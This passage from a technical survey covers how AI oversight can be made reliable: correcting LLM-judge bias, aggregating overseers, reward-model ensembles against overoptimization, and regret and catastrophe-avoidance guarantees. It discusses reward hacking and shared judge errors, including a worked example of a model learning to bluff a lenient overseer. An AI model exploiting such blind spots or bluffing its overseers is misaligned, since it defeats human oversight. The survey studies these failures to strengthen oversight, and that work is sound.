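A developer who wants to know only how good a model is on average has an easier task. A few verified labels can measure the judge's bias, and the judge can then score a large number of further answers. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict. With $n$ verified answers and $N$ others, the corrected estimate is

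$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \tilde s + \frac{1}{n} \sum (s - \tilde s).$$

The second term estimates the judge's bias from the verified answers and removes it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much this can help. With the best weighting of the correction and unlimited judge verdicts, $n$ labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

labels without a judge, where $r$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this is at most $2n$. The judge can therefore save at most half of the labels.

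The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes/no questions correctly and the judge 85%, and the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own. If their mistakes are independent, 1,000 ground-truth labels combined with the judge's verdicts estimate the model's accuracy about as precisely as 1,350 labels alone. If the judge instead makes all of the model's mistakes plus some of its own, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 1,006. The judge's uncorrected verdicts would then also overestimate the model's accuracy, at 95% instead of 90%.

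An uncorrected judge can even reverse a ranking. If several models answer yes/no questions and are right whenever the judge is right, they disagree with it only where it is wrong, so the better models get lower scores. In experiments on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when a strong judge evaluated much weaker models.

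The theorem covers any cheap yes/no verdict, including the combined verdict of a panel. A panel can avoid the limit only if it is more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is difficult if the judges make the same mistakes as the model.

### Combining forecasts with no track record

Sometimes the aggregator has no history and sees only one forecast from each overseer. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies this case for yes/no questions. Each expert has some private evidence and reports a correct probability given that evidence. The aggregator knows neither the evidence nor the experts' prior probability. Its regret is the most by which its expected square loss can exceed that of someone who knows both.

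Without further assumptions, the aggregator can do no better than always forecasting 1/2, which has a regret of at most 1/4. Suppose two experts each see one of two fair coins, and the answer is yes if the coins differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, so the aggregator always sees two forecasts of 50%, even though the two coins together determine the answer.

Assumptions about how the experts are related help a great deal when there are only two.

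| What the aggregator knows | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how two experts are related | 0.25 |
| One of two experts has all of the other's evidence and more | 0.0225 |
| Two experts have independent evidence, given the answer | Between 0.0225 and 0.0260 |
| Many experts have independent evidence, given the answer | Approaches 0.25 |

In the second case, the best rule gives more weight to forecasts closer to 0 or 1. A simple average has a regret of 0.0625.

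The last row is surprising, since it seems to contradict Condorcet. The difficulty is the unknown prior. If $n$ experts have independent evidence and forecast $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the prior probability of yes is $\mu$, the correct combined probability $P$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{x_i}{1-x_i} - (n-1)\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

Each forecast already includes the prior, so the aggregator must subtract it $n-1$ times. Suppose ten experts all say 70%. If the prior was 50%, each found evidence for yes, and the combined probability is 99.98%. If the prior was 80%, each found evidence against, and the combined probability is about 2%. Without the prior, an aggregator can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't benefit from having ten experts.

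Developers may know each overseer's accuracy from testing it separately, but not how the overseers' mistakes are correlated. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues) reports a result by De Oliveira and colleagues that, in this situation, the rule with the best guaranteed performance is to follow the single best expert and ignore the rest.

The panel of A, B and C shows why. Following A gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the correlations. No rule can guarantee more, because B and C might be noisy copies of A. If B repeats A's verdict but flips it at random 1.7% of the time, B is right on 79% of questions and adds no information. The majority vote is right 88.6% of the time if the overseers are independent, but only 68.5% of the time under the worst possible correlations.

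If the experts are equally good, following one of them at random gives the best guarantee. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* proves that, with enough such experts, this also minimizes regret relative to someone who knows how the experts are correlated.

These are worst-case results, and a developer with evidence that the overseers are nearly independent should still let them vote. But on each of the four datasets, Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel or came within 0.2 points of it, so the cautious rule would have lowered scores very little, if at all. Following that rule requires enough verified labels to identify the best overseer, and agreement rates are a poor substitute for those labels.

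### People who defer to the model

Human overseers don't share a model's training, so their errors might be independent of the model's. They can lose that independence by consulting the model they are supposed to check.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of the model's. The person then catches 80% of the model's mistakes. If the person instead accepts the model's answer unchecked on a random half of the questions, their accuracy rises to 85%, but they catch only 40% of the model's mistakes. The two are now wrong together on 6% of questions, up from 2%. A developer who looked only at the person's accuracy would wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

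In the two studies reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told evaluators that the model they were judging was right most of the time but not always. None of the simple forms of assistance they tried gave an overall advantage. In the first study, though, showing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the second, people who researched a question online became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was incorrect.

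Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from earlier work that had reached more optimistic conclusions about such methods. The human evaluators in that work probably succeeded in part because they had knowledge that the models lacked, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

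## Ensembles of reward models under optimization

When a developer picks answers by a panel's combined score, or trains a model to raise that score, the panel's errors help determine which answers come up. They don't have this effect when the developer only measures the model. Suppose a model writes 32 equally good answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The average score across all 32 answers is about right. But best-of-K selection keeps the answer with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest positive error, and its score is about two points too high on average.

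Training against a reward model changes what the language model writes. If the reward model overrates bulleted lists, the language model learns to write more of them, and the reward model then scores answers unlike those it was trained on. This can cause overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Combining several reward models helps if they overrate different answers, since an answer that one overrates will probably get a more accurate score from the others. However, training can still lead the language model to answers that all of them overrate, even if it almost never wrote such answers at the start.

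### Rules for combining scores

Let $r_1(a), \dots, r_J(a)$ be the scores that $J$ reward models give answer $a$. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining these scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty.

$$R_{\text{mean}}(a) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j(a), \qquad R_{\min}(a) = \min_j r_j(a),$$

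$$R_{\text{pen}}(a) = R_{\text{mean}}(a) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \big(r_j(a) - R_{\text{mean}}(a)\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules, because both give an answer less than its mean score when the reward models disagree about it. The table applies the rules to three invented answers.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
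|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, but fools one reward model | 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, but fools all three | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answer that fools one reward model beats the correct answer when the scores are averaged. Both conservative rules prevent this, but the answer that fools every reward model wins under all three rules.

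A fourth rule averages the reward models' internal weights instead of their scores. If reward model $j$ has weights $\theta_j$, the combined score is

$$R_{\text{weights}}(a) = r_{\bar\theta}(a), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \theta_j.$$

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, describe WARM, the best-known version of weight averaging, as a way to avoid running several reward models on every answer. *Rewarded soups* (2023) relies on the finding that averaging the weights of neural networks gives a working network when they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. This suggests that weight averaging is unsuitable for reward models with different pretraining.

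The minimum and the variance penalty also require scores on a common scale, but a Bradley-Terry reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. If one reward model's scores happen to be ten points lower than the others', the minimum rule just follows that reward model. The mean doesn't have this problem, because such a shift changes every answer's mean equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the zero point by adding a small penalty to the training loss,

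$$\eta\,\big(r(a^+) + r(a^-)\big)^2,$$

where $a^+$ is the answer people preferred and $a^-$ the one they rejected. This pushes the two scores toward a sum of zero.

### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues were the first to test ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings would cost too much. They therefore used a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model labels the training data for the smaller reward models and later scores the answers that optimization produces.

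The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Ensembles usually had five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

One study compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models, using best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates. There was no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules still beat a single reward model, with gold scores up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones.

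Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward models. Best-of-K selection moves the distribution of answers by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most

$$\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is only 8.4 nats for 12,500 candidates, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. Here the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues also had to penalize the language model for diverging from its starting point. With either conservative rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and cost almost no performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

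Disagreement among the reward models helps explain why the conservative rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model toward answers that some reward models rated much higher than others.

### What makes an ensemble diverse

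Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the source of the differences between reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their "pretrain ensembles" combined five reward models that each came from a different pretrained copy, while their "fine-tune ensembles" combined five from the same copy. Coste and colleagues used fine-tune ensembles.

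The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation of their accuracy was below one percentage point at every model size. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers.

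Pretrain ensembles accordingly did better than fine-tune ensembles. With best-of-K selection on the summarization task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting model's summary 90% of the time for a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. The ensemble figures are for the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum was worse overall, although conservative rules did slightly better than the mean on summarization with the smaller reward models. The choice of rule mattered less than the earlier experiments might suggest.

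Under reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell in many runs with single reward models and fine-tune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, this happened only at the smallest size. But the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data.

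They also looked for specific habits that the language models had picked up, and found several that ensembles did not prevent.

- A chat assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
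- When the reward models scored factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

In each case, a pretrain ensemble produced the same habit as its individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

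This helps explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their label noise was random, so it did not favor any particular kind of answer, and ensembles handle that kind of error best. Human preferences do lean toward features such as length, and every reward model that learns from them can exaggerate the same tendency.

### Cheaper ensembles and better uncertainty estimates

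Later work has tried to make ensembles more efficient. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three scoring layers to one shared language model and used the minimum of the three scores. This gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models, with less memory and training time. The experiments with T5 make this result less surprising. If separately fine-tuned copies already share many errors, sharing most of the network may make the ensemble only slightly worse.

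Fu and Xue take a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions and copy some of its layers into eight "experts". They train the result as a reward model on preference data, then merge the experts back into a single network. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions of this method with four or six experts active at a time generally reached higher gold scores than the mean, the minimum, the variance penalty and WARM, but the gold scores still declined after their peak. The gold model had also learned from the same preference data as the reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge can miss overoptimization in that situation. The reward models were also weak, since on human comparisons of helpfulness the ensembles were right about 55% of the time and the best merged model 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

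Conservative rules also depend on having a good estimate of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to get one:

- several small scoring networks on top of one shared language model;
- several sets of lightweight fine-tuning weights;
- repeated scoring with random parts of the network switched off;
- a Bayesian calculation on the final scoring layer.

Each method puts an interval around every score, and a comparison between two answers counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. The ranking rewards correct confident verdicts and penalizes wrong ones. No method was consistently best, and the size and starting point of the underlying language model mattered most. Methods that trained only the scoring part did much better when the language model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model, a step most earlier studies had omitted.

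The *RewardUQ* tests used fixed sets of answers, not answers from a model trained to get high scores. An uncertainty estimate that works on ordinary answers may fail on the trained model's answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a method during optimization in simple grid environments and simulated robots. The method lowers a reward when several value estimates or simulated annotators disagree with each other, and it cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. It assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is at most an increasing function of that disagreement. Shared errors break this assumption because reward models can agree closely on a score that is far too high, and no one can detect the mistake from their scores alone.

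A developer can get around this limit with a few trusted scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of gold-scored answers to tune the weights of a pool of models. The method chooses weights to maximize the gold score of the answers that the optimization produces, whereas stacking would choose the weights that best predict the gold scores. It therefore penalizes a combination that predicts well on ordinary answers but is easy to exploit.

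### Conservative training before the reward models

Developers can also be cautious earlier, by keeping the language model close to its starting point when they first train it on preferences. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this caution can make the model more likely to exploit reward models later.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, set by a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. They then trained each version to raise the average score of three small reward models, and tracked its accuracy on the math problems in GSM8K. To measure reward hacking, they divided the score and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which the relative score exceeded the relative accuracy during training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most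 conservative version showed the most reward hacking.

One reason to doubt this conclusion is that three numbers come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. Another is that the coefficient $\beta$ also set the strength of the divergence penalty in the second stage, so the three versions differed in more than their earlier training. The totals also leave out every moment when accuracy was ahead of the score, which was most of the time. Finally, in the least conservative run, the difference between the two fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that some starting values were close to zero and made the measure unstable.

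The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, and that this makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three versions had nearly the same entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the derivation in the paper's appendix shows entropy increasing with $\beta$, contrary to the claim it is meant to prove. At most, the result is a reason to check whether a cautious first stage protects the second.

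### How much selection can exploit

For best-of-K selection, Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how far the winning answer's score can exceed its quality. Let the panel's average score for candidate $k$ be

$$R_k = q_k + \bar b + z_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the candidate's true quality, $\bar b$ is the panel's average offset on this prompt, and $z_k$ is the remaining error, which averages zero over the candidates the model might write. Assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$, in the sense that

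$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda.$$

The errors of different candidates don't have to be independent. If the system selects the candidate with the highest average score, the expected overstatement is then at most

$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

The proof is short. The selected candidate's error is at most the largest error among the $K$ candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest. For any positive $\lambda$,

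$$e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_k z_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

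As in the bound for Hedge, one term falls and the other rises as $\lambda$ grows. They are equal at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, where their sum is $\sqrt{2v \ln K}$.

A similar argument limits the loss in quality. The selected candidate scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its quality is lower by at most the difference between their errors. The offset $\bar b$ cancels because it is the same for every candidate. The expected loss is therefore at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$.

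Suppose each reward model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for correlated errors then gives $v = 1$ for one reward model, 0.625 for four, and 0.5 in the limit of infinitely many. The table uses $K = 32$ and no offset. Its last two columns also assume that quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality has variance 1.

| Reward models | Variance $v$ | Bound on overstatement | Actual expected overstatement | Expected quality of the selected answer |
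|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

A perfect judge would select answers with an expected quality of 2.07. Using four reward models instead of one cuts the overstatement by 31% but raises quality by only 11%. Adding infinitely many more would bring little further improvement.

More search can also undo the benefit of a larger panel. With four reward models, the bound returns to 2.63 once the system chooses among 256 candidates instead of 32. With infinitely many reward models, it returns to 2.63 at 1,024 candidates.

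To use the bound, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, because $v$ includes the error that all the reward models share.

### An audit of every panel

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of real judges. They formed all 31 possible panels from five judges. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and the final test used 120 of these problems. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer when all five judges scored all 32 answers.

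| Rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models confounders that judges share | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of errors | 13 |
| Perfect selection | 44 |

None of the rules was distinguishable from the plain mean. The three that beat it did so by one problem, and all of them missed most of the available correct answers.

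Using an ensemble at all made more difference than the choice of rule. The five-judge panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge. On a scale where a correct answer has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, it also reduced overstatement by 0.107, nearly four times the gain in quality.

An earlier audit in the same paper showed a similar pattern with two other sets of answers. Going from one judge to four reduced overstatement by 33% and 46%, while the loss in quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. That audit is weaker evidence because it used only one panel of four and measured quality with another learned judge.

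Scores that overstate quality by less are still useful to a developer who relies on them to decide whether a model is ready for release. For the people who receive the answers, the gain in quality matters most.

The main audit covered only one dataset and one language model. The model got only about 3% of its attempts right, so the comparison between rules depends on a handful of problems. Stronger models may make more convincing mistakes, and the rules could then differ more.

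Afrin and Shihab also used the data to compute a certificate, an upper limit on the error that holds with a stated probability. The limit was valid but uninformative. In all 855 cases they examined, it was as large as the scale allowed because the sample was far too small to estimate the variance.

### When the minimum is a guarantee

The minimum rule can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many candidates the system searches. Suppose all the reward models use the same scale as true quality, and for every answer at least one of them does not overrate it. The minimum score is then never higher than the answer's quality. Let $\hat a$ be the answer with the highest minimum score and $a^*$ the truly best answer. Then

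$$q(\hat a) \;\ge\; R_{\min}(\hat a) \;\ge\; R_{\min}(a^*).$$

The loss in quality is therefore at most $q(a^*) - R_{\min}(a^*)$, the amount by which the lowest reward-model score underrates the best answer. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it also covers answers that a model learned to write during training, as long as the condition still holds for them.

Adding reward models to an ensemble makes it more likely that at least one of them does not overrate a given answer, but it also lowers the minimum score. If the models' errors are independent and standard normal, the lowest of five scores underrates an answer by 1.16 points on average, and the lowest of 20 by 1.87. This may be one reason why using the minimum often does no better than using the mean.

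The condition that at least one reward model does not overrate the answer is also hard to meet. If each of five reward models overrates half of all answers and their errors are independent, all five overrate one answer in 32. If their errors are normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, all five overrate one answer in six. The minimum score is then too high for about five of every 32 candidates, and choosing the answer with the highest minimum score favors those five.

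If every member of an ensemble overrates the same kind of answer, taking the minimum score still rewards it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of their factual-consistency ensemble led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Taking the minimum would not have removed that incentive, since even the harshest member gave such summaries higher scores.

### Regret when the model reacts

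Afrin and Shihab prove that the best-of-K bound still holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores, if each new candidate's error meets the same condition given everything that has happened so far. They add that this condition can fail when a model trains against the panel. Once the model has learned to write answers that the panel overrates, the errors on its new answers no longer average zero.

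Regret bounds for expert advice need no such condition, but they compare losses only on the sequence of answers that the aggregator's own verdicts produced. Let $a_t(h)$ be the answer a model gives in round $t$ after training on a history of verdicts $h$. Write $\ell_t(a)$ for the aggregator's loss on answer $a$ in that round and $\ell_k(a)$ for overseer $k$'s loss. If $h$ is the aggregator's own history, its ordinary regret against overseer $k$ is

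$$\sum_t \ell_t\big(a_t(h)\big) - \sum_t \ell_k\big(a_t(h)\big).$$

Policy regret compares the aggregator with what would have happened if it had followed overseer $k$ from the start. If $h^{(k)}$ is the history that overseer $k$'s verdicts would have produced, the policy regret is

$$\sum_t \ell_t\big(a_t(h)\big) - \sum_t \ell_k\big(a_t(h^{(k)})\big).$$

An overseer that makes fewer errors on a model's early answers can still be worse to train on. Suppose a lenient overseer misjudges 5% of the early answers and a strict one misjudges 10%, but the lenient overseer's errors include approving clumsy bluffs. A model that trains on the lenient overseer's verdicts learns within 1,000 rounds to bluff so well that both overseers are wrong 40% of the time. A model that trains on the strict overseer's verdicts never learns to bluff, because that overseer rejects clumsy bluffs.

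| | First 1,000 rounds | Next 9,000 rounds | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator that follows the lenient overseer | 50 | 3,600 | 3,650 |
| Strict overseer on the same answers | 100 | 3,600 | 3,700 |
| Strict overseer, if the aggregator had followed it from the start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aggregator's ordinary regret against the strict overseer is −50, which looks excellent, but its policy regret is 2,650. A method such as Hedge could behave similarly and still satisfy its bound, because the lenient overseer has the better record on the answers the model actually gave.

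No aggregator can guarantee low policy regret without some assumption about how the model reacts to verdicts. Suppose the first verdict alone determines whether the model permanently acquires a bad habit, and nothing indicates which of two overseers will give the safe verdict. Any aggregator then has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two cases, and it can never recover the loss.

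The problem is easier if old verdicts lose their influence after a known number of rounds. The aggregator can then follow one overseer for a long stretch, ignore the first part, and judge the overseer by the rest. A language model's habits may not fade this way, but a developer can go back to a saved copy of the model and train a separate copy against each overseer, or against each rule for combining them. This allows the comparison that policy regret requires.

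Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both trained a separate language model against each kind of ensemble. Their experiments therefore compare the combination rules on the answers each one leads to, which a regret bound does not do. But both studies relied on AI judges to measure the results, so they would miss any error that those judges share with the ensembles.

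## Guarantees when some mistakes cannot be undone

A regret bound limits only the total loss, so it is a sensible guarantee when later good verdicts can make up for a bad one. With ten overseers and 10,000 questions, Hedge's bound allows about 107 extra mistakes. If one of them is approving the permanent destruction of a hospital's records, the other 106 being harmless doesn't make up for it.

Giving the serious mistake a larger loss doesn't solve this. Hedge's bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so if a catastrophe is a thousand times worse than an ordinary mistake, the developer has to score the catastrophe as 1 and the ordinary mistake as 0.001. The bound is still 107, which is now equal to the loss from 107 catastrophes.

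### The case for online guarantees

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), still considers regret bounds the best starting point. He wants to work out what people could safely build with a good predictor before anyone has one, so he needs an exact definition of "good". *Online guarantees and AI control* compares two definitions. A batch guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the training data, but real cases rarely meet that condition. An online guarantee is a regret bound against a comparison class of predictors, and it covers any sequence of cases.

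Christiano also describes how a system could satisfy an online guarantee and still be useless. If a system only has to match a human forecaster's total log loss, it could beat the human by 0.05 nats on each of 10,000 trivial questions, for a total of 500 nats. It could then do 5 nats worse than the human on each of 100 important questions and still match the human's total. Doing 5 nats worse means giving the true answer less than 1% of the probability that the human gave it.

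To fix this, Christiano proposes adding modified versions of the system to the comparison class. One of these is a team in which a person consults the system but makes the important forecasts alone. The team would keep the surplus and avoid the losses, so the system would have high regret against it. Christiano calls this approach unsatisfying, and it still bounds only the total regret. Against a thousand such modifications, regret under log loss can reach ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is enough for the system to assign the truth a thousandth of the probability it should have in one important forecast.

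### An oracle for catastrophes

In a separate proposal, Christiano treats a catastrophe as an event that must not happen even once. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward and a transcript of what the agent saw and did. An oracle can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic, including an invented one, but the agent can't consult it during a real episode. Christiano measures performance by the chance of a catastrophe and by the total reward if none occurs. The benchmark is the best policy in a class that never makes a catastrophic decision. (A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation.)

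With unlimited use of the oracle, the developer can train the agent before each real episode.

1. Search all possible environments for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript.
2. If the search finds one, add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again.
3. If it finds none, run the real episode.

The agent then makes its catastrophic mistakes only in imagined episodes. The search takes exponentially long, so Christiano suggests replacing it with a second AI system that tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough on its own.

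The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions and not just the outcomes, since in some environments disaster follows whatever the agent does. A person may be able to judge a weak system's decisions, but a more capable system might take harmful actions that look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. But these overseers are fallible too. If a panel serves as the oracle and all its members approve the same kind of harmful action, the search will never find that action, so training will never discourage it.

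### Asking a mentor

Without an oracle or other help, an agent may have no safe way to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Any agent has to guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess.

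An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), therefore lets the agent ask a mentor what to do. In round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a high average payoff, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

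If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action on input $x$, the regret is

$$R_T^{\times} = \ln \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m(x_t)) - \ln \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% of the mentor's. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Later rounds can't undo earlier risks, so an agent that expects more rounds has to be more careful in each one.

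The agent never sees the payoffs, because people observe disasters and not their probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and it can apply them only to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a past input $x'$ on a new input $x$ costs at most $L$ times the distance between the two:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

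For example, if a doctor safely ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a similar 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. If there are far more sections than questions the agent asks the mentor, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action adds an average risk of $L/(4f)$, so the regret over $T$ rounds is about $LT/(8f)$.

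With $L = 1$, a million rounds, 10,000 questions to the mentor and 100,000 sections, the agent has about a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. With a billion rounds, a million questions and about 32 million sections, the chance falls to about 2%. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this chance approaches zero for every algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds.

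### When asking works

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition. The first requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that when some policy in the class is always right, a learner can keep its total mistakes below a fixed limit, even if an opponent picks the inputs. The second requires only a finite VC dimension, another measure of a class's complexity, but also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in any small region. The example with many sections meets neither condition, because the class of possible mentors gets more complex as the number of rounds grows.

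The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of whether the input is familiar.

1. Use Hedge to draw a policy from a finite list, asking the mentor in a random share of the rounds to update the weights.
2. Find the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose the action that the policy recommends. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits how much risk each one adds. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the agent makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each adding at most $L/10{,}000$ of risk. The total added risk is on the order of $0.01L$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

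The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T$ if the inputs stay within a fixed region. The table gives the powers of $T$ for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret | Share of rounds with a question | Extra rounds needed to halve the regret |
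|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 2.1 million times as many |

Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the bound would guarantee little for a language model unless someone found a representation with far fewer dimensions that still captured the danger.

The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy is in the class, but it doesn't require the mentor to be right. A developer could use a panel's majority vote as the mentor, and the agent would then be about as safe as the panel. If most of the panel approves the same dangerous action, the agent will learn to take it.

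In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent acts in an environment that never resets, where some changes are permanent. They measure a form of policy regret against the mentor, which includes all the later reward lost because of an early mistake. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

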